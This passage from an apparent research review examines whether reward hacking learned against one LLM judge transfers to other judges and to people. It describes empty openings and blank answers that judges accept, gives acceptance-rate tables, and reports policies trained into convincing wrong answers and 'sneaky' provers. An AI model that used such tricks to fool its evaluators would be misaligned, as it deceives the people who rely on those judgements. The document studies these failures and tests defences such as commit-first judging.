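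Disagreement among reward models is also an unreliable warning sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors. The researchers thought this was partly because all the reward models came from the same language model.

### Empty answers that judges accept

A more direct test of worst cases is to find something that fools one judge and try it on others. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that, when added to the end of any text, would raise the score given by a small language model, FlanT5-xl. A four-word phrase raised the model's average score for the overall quality of dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5. They then tried their phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5.

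The phrases meant to raise scores for how well a reply continued the conversation transferred to nearly all of these models. Transfer was weaker when the stronger models judged overall quality, and mixed when the texts were summaries. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases, perhaps because the longer ones had begun to overfit to FlanT5-xl. FlanT5-xl was also much harder to fool when it had to choose between two texts instead of scoring one. This was transfer in the strict sense, though all these judges are long out of date.

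Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across such phrases by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy stopped solving problems and began submitting short openings that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

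Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers on 12 judges, using five sets of questions. Some were openings like these, and others were a punctuation mark or a blank space. The last column of the table shows the results for a single word that announces a solution, used as the answer to school maths problems.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | One-word opening, school maths |
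|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 5.9% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to reject empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The openings were found in training against Qwen2.5-72B, so the other judges are new overseers. Llama 3 70B accepted the one-word opening almost as often as Qwen2.5-72B did, GPT-4o less than half as often, and General-Verifier almost never. The openings do transfer, but very unevenly. Zhao and his co-authors probably chose phrases they knew were effective, so the rates may not be typical of everything a policy might learn.

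Judges with similar averages can fail on different problem sets. On school maths, o1 accepted 17.6% of the empty answers and Claude 4.7%. On competition maths, o1 accepted 0.4% and Claude 28.2%. A judge's weakness can also depend on exact wording. General-Verifier accepted one opening on 87.0% of the competition problems, but accepted another with much the same meaning on only 0.1%.

How often a judge agreed with GPT-4o on real answers was almost no help in predicting these differences. On an agreement scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.89 and the retrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.91. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty answers, while the retrained model accepted almost none.

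Two overseers that use the same model don't necessarily share a blind spot, because changing the prompt or how the model reaches its verdict can change what it accepts. When Zhao and his co-authors left the question out of the prompt, so that Qwen2.5-72B compared only the submitted answer with the correct one, its acceptance of empty answers to school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Having Qwen2.5-7B reason in writing and take a majority vote over five attempts raised its acceptance of empty answers to the same problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

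Most judges have some flaw, but it may not be the same one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, describes a search run separately on each judge for answer-like text that fools it. The resulting text raised false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which is an upper bound according to the review. More realistic additions produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama, but at most 23% on those based on Qwen or Gemma.

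### Which flaw a policy finds

A judge can have a serious flaw that no policy ever exploits. Training can reward a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it, so the judge's acceptance rate is half the story. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a simple product:

rewarded answers per step = answers per step × share showing the pattern × the judge's acceptance rate

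Suppose the policy gives 256 answers in each training step, as it did in their experiments, and 3% of them, or about 7.7, show a certain pattern. A judge that accepts the pattern 63% of the time rewards about 4.8 of these answers per step, while a judge that accepts it 0.4% of the time rewards about one every 33 steps, which gives training almost nothing to reinforce.

Lyu and his co-authors tested this with 14 patterns, including bare symbols, empty openings and unsupported claims to be correct. Their small policy produced only 19 such patterns by itself in 174,760 answers, so they added them in varying amounts to its training examples before reinforcement learning. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest product of two rates, how often the judge accepted the pattern and how often the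 policy produced it. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

The researchers also ran six tests in which they added only two patterns, chosen so that the product and one of its factors predicted different winners. The product predicted the winner correctly in all six. However, the evidence comes from one small policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers planted. A larger policy might discover patterns outside their list.

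Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Training compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so the reward pushes the policy strongly towards it. The push is weaker on easy problems because correct answers earn rewards too. Training is therefore most likely to teach a policy to fool its overseer on tasks the policy can't yet do properly.

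Lyu and colleagues also measured how often each judge accepted each pattern before training. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a bare symbol as the correct answer on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from did so on 13%. A third judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. In the example above, a rate of 13% would give about one rewarded answer per step. No pattern that started below 1.92 rewarded answers per step took hold in the main runs.

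Two judges that share most of their training can evidently have different flaws. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than its parent on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs and its parent in only one. Newer judges from the same company vary as much. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the bare symbol on 84.7% of problems, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted it on none.

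The product rule changes what premise 3 needs to show. Suppose A accepts pattern X 60% of the time and pattern Y 90% of the time, and the policy initially uses X in 3% of its answers and Y in 1%. The policy earns about 4.6 rewards per step from X and about 2.3 from Y, so it should exploit X first. If B accepts Y but never X, B shares A's worst flaw, but the policy's first successful trick won't work on B.

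That protection may not last. Once X appears in most of the policy's answers, Y can still spread if the policy occasionally produces it, because A accepts Y more often than X. This happened in three of the four test runs where the first pattern to dominate had the lower acceptance rate. A developer who tests a policy on a new judge early in training could therefore find no transfer and miss the transfer that appears later.

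### A narrower third premise

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 3, in which capable judges often make the same ordinary mistakes, even when different companies built them, and some simple tricks work on many judges. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a flaw that training exposes in one judge will usually be present in another. Whether the second judge shares the flaw depends on the models, the pattern, the questions and the second judge's instructions.

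To predict transfer, a developer needs to know how often the new judge accepts the particular pattern the policy learned. Suppose a policy trained against Llama 3 70B learned to submit a blank space, which that judge accepted on 95.1% of competition maths problems. Based on Zhao and colleagues' measurements, Claude 4 Sonnet would accept it on 56.2%, GPT-4o on 3.9% and o1 on 0.4%. On school maths, GPT-4o would be the easiest of the three to fool, at 35.9%.

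Tests with empty answers may also underestimate how much judges share blind spots. No judge has a good reason to accept a blank space, so accepting one is more like a bug in a particular system than reliance on a useful feature. Developers can also fix the weakness easily once they know about it. The retrained judge in the table learned to reject empty answers from 20,000 examples of openings without the solutions that followed, and it still judged real answers well. Plausible wrong answers are harder to deal with. Clear explanations and orderly working accompany right answers, so most judges have reason to rely on them, and a judge that ignored them might reject more good work.

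## Wrong answers trained to convince one judge, shown to others

Judges find plausible wrong answers hard to reject, so training on a judge's approval should produce more of them. If the argument is right, these answers will often convince new judges too. Zhou, whose results illustrated the before-and-after test earlier, came closest to testing this directly.

### A policy that marks its own answers

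The main experiment used a form of self-play, in which the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, was both the policy and its training overseer. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems. Then, prompted to act as a strict grader, it scored every answer without access to the correct answer. Training used pairs of answers to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the accepted one.

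Zhou used a program to compare each final answer with the correct number. The result appeared in no prompt and had no effect on training. The 1,319 test problems were new to the policy, so the experiment tests a fixed habit rather than the reuse of particular answers. To keep accuracy low and leave plenty of wrong answers to study, Zhou switched off the policy's usual reasoning and made it answer in a short fixed format.

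Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the share of all answers it accepted) rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy stayed near 20%.

The pass rate mixes right and wrong answers:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

In the run with the most detailed results, 20.9% of answers were right before training. The judge accepted 96.4% of these and 65.1% of the wrong ones, for an overall pass rate of about 71.6% (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651). After training, it still accepted about 96% of right answers but accepted 90.6% of wrong ones, so almost all of the rise in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

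Training might have made the judge more lenient, since the judge and the policy were one model, but that alone can't explain the result. A frozen copy of the original judge, tested on 128 of the problems, also accepted more of the wrong answers, 89% compared with 65%. A change in which problems the policy got wrong can't explain much either, since the policy got about as many wrong as before. The control policy, rewarded for correct answers, became about three percentage points more accurate, and the judge still overestimated its accuracy by about as much as before.

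The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than the ones it had accepted before, so the policy hadn't just learned to write more. The later answers had a tidy structure but faulty arithmetic.

### How the new judges responded

Zhou gave the same answers to four other judges. The table shows their false-positive rates in the run with the smallest effect. A false-positive rate that starts at 76% can rise by at most 24 points, so the last column shows each rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

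| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training overseer) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |

All four new judges accepted more wrong answers after training, so the deception transferred, though how much depended on the judge. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by only about 9 points, from 48% before training to 57% after.

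The other two runs must have affected Llama more. Zhou combined Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel's false-positive rate, averaged over the three runs, rose from 44% to 65%. Llama must therefore have accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers on average, which suggests that its own false-positive rate rose by an average of about 17 points or more.

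Llama also got worse at recognising right answers. In the run shown in the table, the share it accepted fell from 75% to 65%, so by the end it hardly distinguished them from wrong ones.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of transfer between model families. Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both the policy and the training overseer, and repeated the training five times. The Gemma judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs, and didn't rise in the other two. Qwen3-4B, which wasn't used in training, then judged the answers from three of the five runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% for the two runs where the policy had learned to convince Gemma, and fell to 31% for the one where it hadn't. The training procedure was the same each time, so further training by itself can't explain the rise in Qwen's rate.

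These Gemma answers differed from the short, tidy ones the Qwen policy had learned to write. In the runs that fooled the judge, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. The answers may therefore have fooled other judges partly because they were long and unfinished, rather than because their mistakes were convincing.

### Plausibility as the shared feature

Zhou explains the transfer with a simple model. A judge without the correct answer can only assess how plausible an answer looks. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks plausible, and their verdicts are otherwise unrelated. Plausibility is then a shared feature in the narrow sense that premise 3 requires.

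For example, judges A and B each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones. If half of the wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 50% of them. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept the same wrong answer 25% of the time. But both are likely to accept the plausible ones, so the actual figure is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

or 41%. Now suppose someone trains the policy on A's approval alone until 90% of its wrong answers are plausible. A's false-positive rate rises to 82%. B's also rises to 82%, although B had no part in the training, and both judges together accept 73%.

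The correlation between the two judges' verdicts falls from 0.64 to 0.39 during this training, even though they jointly accept far more wrong answers.

The same model shows why adding judges doesn't solve the problem. Right answers are usually plausible too. If each judge independently accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of plausible wrong ones, a panel of two that must agree accepts 81% of each. A panel of ten accepts 35% of each, so it is stricter but no better at telling right answers from plausible wrong ones. Zhou proves more generally that under any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never counts against it, making wrong answers more plausible never makes the panel less likely to accept them.

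The measured verdicts partly fit the model. After training, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts had been independent. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.38. Llama's small rise is also possible under the model, because the acceptance rate of a judge that accepts 60% of plausible wrong answers and 40% of implausible ones would rise only from 50% to 58% in the example above.

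But the model doesn't explain why Llama rejected more correct answers after training, since nothing in it would make correct answers look worse. The policy had presumably changed its answers in some other way that made Llama, but not the other judges, more likely to reject them. The model is also hard to refute, because nobody measured plausibility separately from the judges' verdicts. Other shared weaknesses could produce the same correlations.

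### Panels of judges

In the run shown in the table, the three-judge panel accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

Using the panel as the reward raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. In the same experiment, the rate of a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, rose from 56% to 85%. When the policy trained only on its own approval, Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 57% to 77%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of problems, but it matches the results with images, where attacks optimized against several source models transferred better.

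*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with four evaluators from different developers. The policy's reward was the average of their scores, which made it smoother during training but didn't stop the reward hacking. The policy seemed to find strategies that worked across the evaluators. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that judges agree when they all make the same error, so disagreement within a panel wouldn't reveal such strategies.

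A panel of judges can be little better than its best member, or even worse, when nobody is optimizing against it. In Kohli's test of nine judges, the majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main set of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another set, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

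Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with strict judges providing the reward. The judges tended to doubt right answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the trained models refused most such questions. Training with a majority vote of five judges had the same result. Four of the judges were each from a different developer, yet when one of them rejected a right answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

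A more varied panel may help. On one set of comparisons about safety, Hossain and colleagues found that a panel mixing leading models with small open ones had the most accurate majority vote. It was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models from different companies. The improvement is modest, and they didn't train a policy against the mixed panel.

### Making the judge answer first

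One defence worked after Zhou revised it. In both versions, the judge could see the policy's answer from the start. The first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

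A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning available, that error rate was about 7%. The 71.9% false-positive rate is ten times this limit, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's solution when it had only been told to solve the problem. When it had to commit to an answer first, it wrote down the correct one 97% of the time.

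In the Gemma experiment, Qwen3-4B was a new overseer, and it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from the two runs that had fooled Gemma. When it had to solve the problems first, it accepted 0.5% and 1.0% of the same answers, so it could evidently find the right answers. This is good evidence that the wrong answers transferred because their appearance influenced the verdict, and that solving the problems first removed this influence.

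Answering first also gave the judge more room to think, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of committing to an answer. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problem had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 256 for an ordinary verdict. Some of the improvement may come from this extra reasoning.

The defence also works as a training reward. When Zhou trained the policy on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward no longer trained the policy to be convincing, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

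A judge that can't solve the problem gains nothing from answering it before judging. On programming problems, committing to a solution first made the smallest Qwen judge slightly easier to fool, while the larger ones improved. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search repeatedly generated short programs and kept the ones that scored best, with half the score coming from the judge and half from visible tests. Hidden tests then showed whether the programs worked.

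| Task | High-scoring but faulty programs with an ordinary judge, two runs | The same when the judge solved the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the first task, the faulty programs also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one of the two runs, the search ended with programs exactly as accurate as that solution.

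This is a small study, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The success on the first task may also be partly luck, since Claude solved it in only one of three separate attempts. But the failure on the second task fits Zhou's limit, and wrong answers could still transfer if a policy learns common ones that several judges would give themselves.

Few developers seem to use this defence by default. Gozel examined 24 standard judge set-ups from eight evaluation toolkits and found none that required the judge to commit to its own answer. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with the candidate's answer already in view, much like the one that failed in Zhou's experiment.

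### Where the effect is small

Most of Zhou's training experiments used school maths with the policy's reasoning suppressed. When the policy could reason in writing, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the judge overestimated it by only 9 to 13 percentage points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge slightly underestimated it.

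A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a judge can overestimate the accuracy of a policy that is 84% accurate by at most 16 points. The individual wrong answers may still be convincing. In one run with 84% accuracy, the judge overestimated accuracy by less than 9 points but accepted 54% of the wrong answers. High overall accuracy wouldn't help someone who relied on one of those wrong answers.

Training can produce convincing errors even when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths with its reasoning on, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak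 accuracy from about 73% to 75%. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

### How far judges differ

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared training overseers directly. The policies, two small Qwen2.5 models, trained on school maths problems against judges that never changed. For example, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a wrong answer to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

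Wang measured how far each judge's false-positive rate had moved towards 100%, as in the last column of the table of Zhou's judges. Late in training, for the smaller policy, the figure was 37% with a Qwen2.5 judge, 67% with a Llama 3.1 judge and 85% with an OLMo-2 judge, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Size within a family made a bigger difference, with the figure falling from 97% to 82% to 37% for Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally resisted better.

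Transfer was weak in this study. Wang gave a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. For answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, the measure was 5% with one policy and −18% with the other. The negative figure means that Llama accepted fewer of them than it had before the training. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges transferred better, at 7% to 36%, though some of those that fooled the strongest were correct answers that the scoring program had misread.

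Jailbreaks showed a similar pattern, with attacks on a strict model transferring better to a lenient one than the reverse. A policy that only has to convince a lenient judge can give answers that nobody else would accept. With the weakest Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the judge's acceptance rate reached nearly 100%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar contrast on general writing and instruction-following tasks. They trained policies against small judges and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, evaluate the results. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies came to score well with them, but their scores from the larger judge then fell. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first scored well with the larger judge too. In creative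 writing, GPT-4.1 rated one of these policies above a baseline model about 90% of the time, although the policy's outputs often failed to do what the user had asked.

The larger judge, however, was only partly new, because the small reasoning judges had been trained on its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, policies trained against those judges no longer convinced the larger one. GPT-4.1's verdict is better evidence of transfer, since it came from outside the experiment and compared pairs of outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. But on harder prompts the same policy scored only 39%, and policies built on two other base models didn't do as well.

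Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that after they trained a model against one judge, that judge lost 43% of its accuracy and three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of theirs. These estimates are uncertain, and weak judges or prompts may partly explain the losses.

Short factual answers show much less transfer. Yue and Vance found that, on the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The student had memorised wrong answers that its judge accepted. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the student hadn't learned a general way of fooling its judge. This makes sense if plausibility comes mostly from presentation, because a wrong solution to a maths problem can have clear steps and a confident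 conclusion, while the name of a wrong capital city has no room for either.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds in some cases, including a few where the judges came from different developers. It isn't yet clear that "often" is justified, because the largest rises were for judges related to the training overseer or for Gemma, and most of the judges were small open models, well behind the best now available.

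### Whether a convincing wrong answer is deceptive

Under the functional definition, these answers are deceptive if the policy's convincing style persists because of its wrong answers rather than its right ones.

In Zhou's main experiment, about 72% of the answers that the judge accepted before training were wrong. The judge already accepted nearly all right answers, so unless accuracy improved, training could raise the pass rate much only by getting more wrong answers accepted. The control policy, which wasn't rewarded for convincing mistakes, didn't learn to produce them. The trained policy's behaviour is a fairly clear case of functional deception, even though the experiment doesn't show that the policy recognised its answers as wrong.

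The case is weaker for the policy that reasoned in writing, because only about a tenth of its accepted answers were wrong.

A single wrong answer can't show whether a policy is deceptive. The policy that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 might have made the same mistake before training. To call this deceptive, a researcher would have to show that training on the judge's approval had made such mistakes more common or harder to notice.

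## Whether outputs shaped by machines also mislead people

AI judges from different companies are all language models trained on much the same text. People are the new overseers least like them, so they are the hardest test of transfer. If a policy that learns to convince a model also convinces people, it is exploiting more than a quirk of language models. The earliest experiments on transfer from machines to people used pictures.

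### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Nobody can compute a gradient for a person's judgement, so an attack on human vision has to be made another way. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimized changes to images against ten image classifiers at once. They gave some of these classifiers a filter that blurred the image towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack would rely less on details people can't see.

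Thirty-eight people then sorted pictures into one of two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The changes were up to 32 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, or about 13%. People could notice changes of this size, but with time to look, they would generally still see the original animal or vegetable.

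Any damage to a picture makes it harder to recognise, so Elsayed and his co-authors also turned some of the changes upside down before adding them to the photographs. This kept the amount of distortion the same, but the changes no longer lined up with the picture. On two classifiers they had not used to make the attack, the original changes succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

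People also made more mistakes with the original changes than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They put the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

Another test offered participants only wrong answers. A participant might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the changes only degraded the image, people should pick "dog" half the time. They picked the attacker's category significantly more often than that in all three groups, so the changes carried some meaning for people as well as for classifiers. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

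### Subtle changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and his co-authors removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness steps. People with time to look can see that a picture of an omelette shows an omelette, so the researchers put two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one.

In the most informative version, the attack pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants sometimes had to choose the more cat-like copy and sometimes the more truck-like one. A preference for the clearer or prettier copy would have produced the same choice both times, so it couldn't explain answers that changed with the question.

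The choices of 389 participants matched the attack about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance, averaged over all sizes of change. With the smallest change, less than 1% of the brightness range, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that hadn't been used to make the attack.

The earlier example of two linear classifiers helps interpret this gap. The attack seems to move a person's score slightly in the predicted direction, so it changes the answer only when the person's margin is close to zero. The side-by-side comparison deliberately creates such a case. When people named what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

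Veerabadran and colleagues point out that small shifts could still matter across many people. If a million people each faced an evenly balanced choice, a shift from 50% to 52% would change about 20,000 choices. An overseer who approves or rejects one clearly wrong answer is making a single choice that isn't evenly balanced.

Participants were also more easily swayed by attacks on a source model that relied more on shapes than by attacks on one that relied more on textures. The attacks on the shape-reliant model altered the edges of objects more. People also rely heavily on shape, so this result fits the revised version of premise 2, in which attacks transfer when the source and the target use similar features in similar ways.

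### Guessing a machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people 48 odd patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each pattern came with two labels, and people guessed which one the classifier had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and machines have more in common than such images suggest.

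Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object that anticipating a machine's mistake is very different from making it. Someone can see why a machine would call a golden blob a bagel without believing it is one. This matters for oversight because a person who can predict which outputs will fool a judge is well placed to catch such outputs.

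Zhou and Firestone partly addressed this in another version of the experiment, where they asked people what each picture was without mentioning a machine. With all 48 labels to choose from, 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance. But participants had to pick a label even if the picture looked like nothing to them.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied widely between pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, such as matching a colour to one of the few labels on offer. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

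Wichmann and Geirhos also object that the effects on people are too small and too special to count as adversarial examples. A tiny change can make a classifier mistake almost any picture for almost anything. They conjecture that no such change exists for people. Their challenge is to make people see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas without changing any pixel value by more than 1% of its range.

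The experiment with briefly shown pictures fell far short of this challenge. Its changes were about 13 times too large, its categories were similar, and people saw the pictures so briefly that they got only about three-quarters of the unaltered ones right. The smallest changes in the side-by-side experiment were within the 1% limit, but they shifted choices by only two points.

The objection is convincing as a claim about human vision, but it weakens the argument about overseers less, because nothing limits how far a policy may change its answers.

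### Stronger effects from attack-resistant classifiers

Larger changes can strongly affect people if they come from the right source model. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used attack-resistant classifiers as source models in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

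When the whole change to an image was limited to a length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size made against an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. The results changed little for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

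These results don't meet the crocodile challenge either, because the budget was too large. Each picture consisted of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by an amount c gives a change of length

c × √150,528 ≈ 388c

A budget of 30 therefore allows an average change of about 0.077, or 7.7% of the range. Under the 1% limit, the length could be at most 3.9.

With a change this large, it is also unclear whether people were wrong. If an attack paints dog-like features onto a picture of a frog, "dog" may be a fair description of the result. Elsayed and his co-authors could say that they had fooled people, because people with more time generally saw the original category. Gaziv and his co-authors have no comparable check, because their longest viewing time was under a second.

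The same doubt applies to a more informal demonstration. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience mostly agreed with a classifier that an altered picture of a house showed a road and an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. No pixel value in either picture had changed by more than about 3% of its range. But the demonstration used only two pictures, both of which had already fooled the classifier, and the audience chose from a short list of answers.

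Even attack-resistant classifiers rely on only part of what people use to recognise things. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures that two such classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched a person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other people matched it 85% to 87% of the time.

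The experiment's design partly explains the first of these figures. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must pick one, exactly one classifier matches, so the average has to be 50%. The more informative result is that none of the four classifiers agreed with people much more or less often than the others. A better comparison uses 17 other resistant classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

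Reznik and colleagues point out that attacks can transfer to people even when the model only partly matches them. An attack that works on both a model and people therefore doesn't show that the model would judge other cases as people do.

### A prover trained to fool a small model

A wrong sum stays wrong however well someone presents it, so written answers avoid the doubt about whether the truth has changed. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a large language model, the prover, to solve school maths problems for a much smaller model, the verifier, to check. In the main experiments, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

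The prover's prompt assigned it one of two roles. It earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the "helpful" role, and for incorrect solutions that did so in the "sneaky" role. The reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above the batch average. If the average is 0.2, a prover in the sneaky role earns +0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 1.0, −0.8 for a right solution with the same score, and −1 for any solution that scores below average.

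In each round of training, the researchers first trained a new verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including those from earlier provers. They then trained a new prover against that verifier. Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, most of the steps were sound, and the flaw might be a single sentence of the problem turned into the wrong equation.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As the rounds went on, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions and more accurate at judging the helpful ones. The sneaky prover had learned to give mostly wrong solutions, so lower accuracy on its solutions means people accepted more wrong ones.

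People can become worse at judging a model's solutions even if nobody rewards it for misleading anyone, which is why the comparison between the two roles is useful. Kirchner and his co-authors also trained a prover on correctness alone. Its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people who had 45 seconds for each one judged them more slowly and less accurately. A general loss of clarity can't explain the result for the sneaky role, though, because the same model's helpful solutions became easier to judge over the same rounds.

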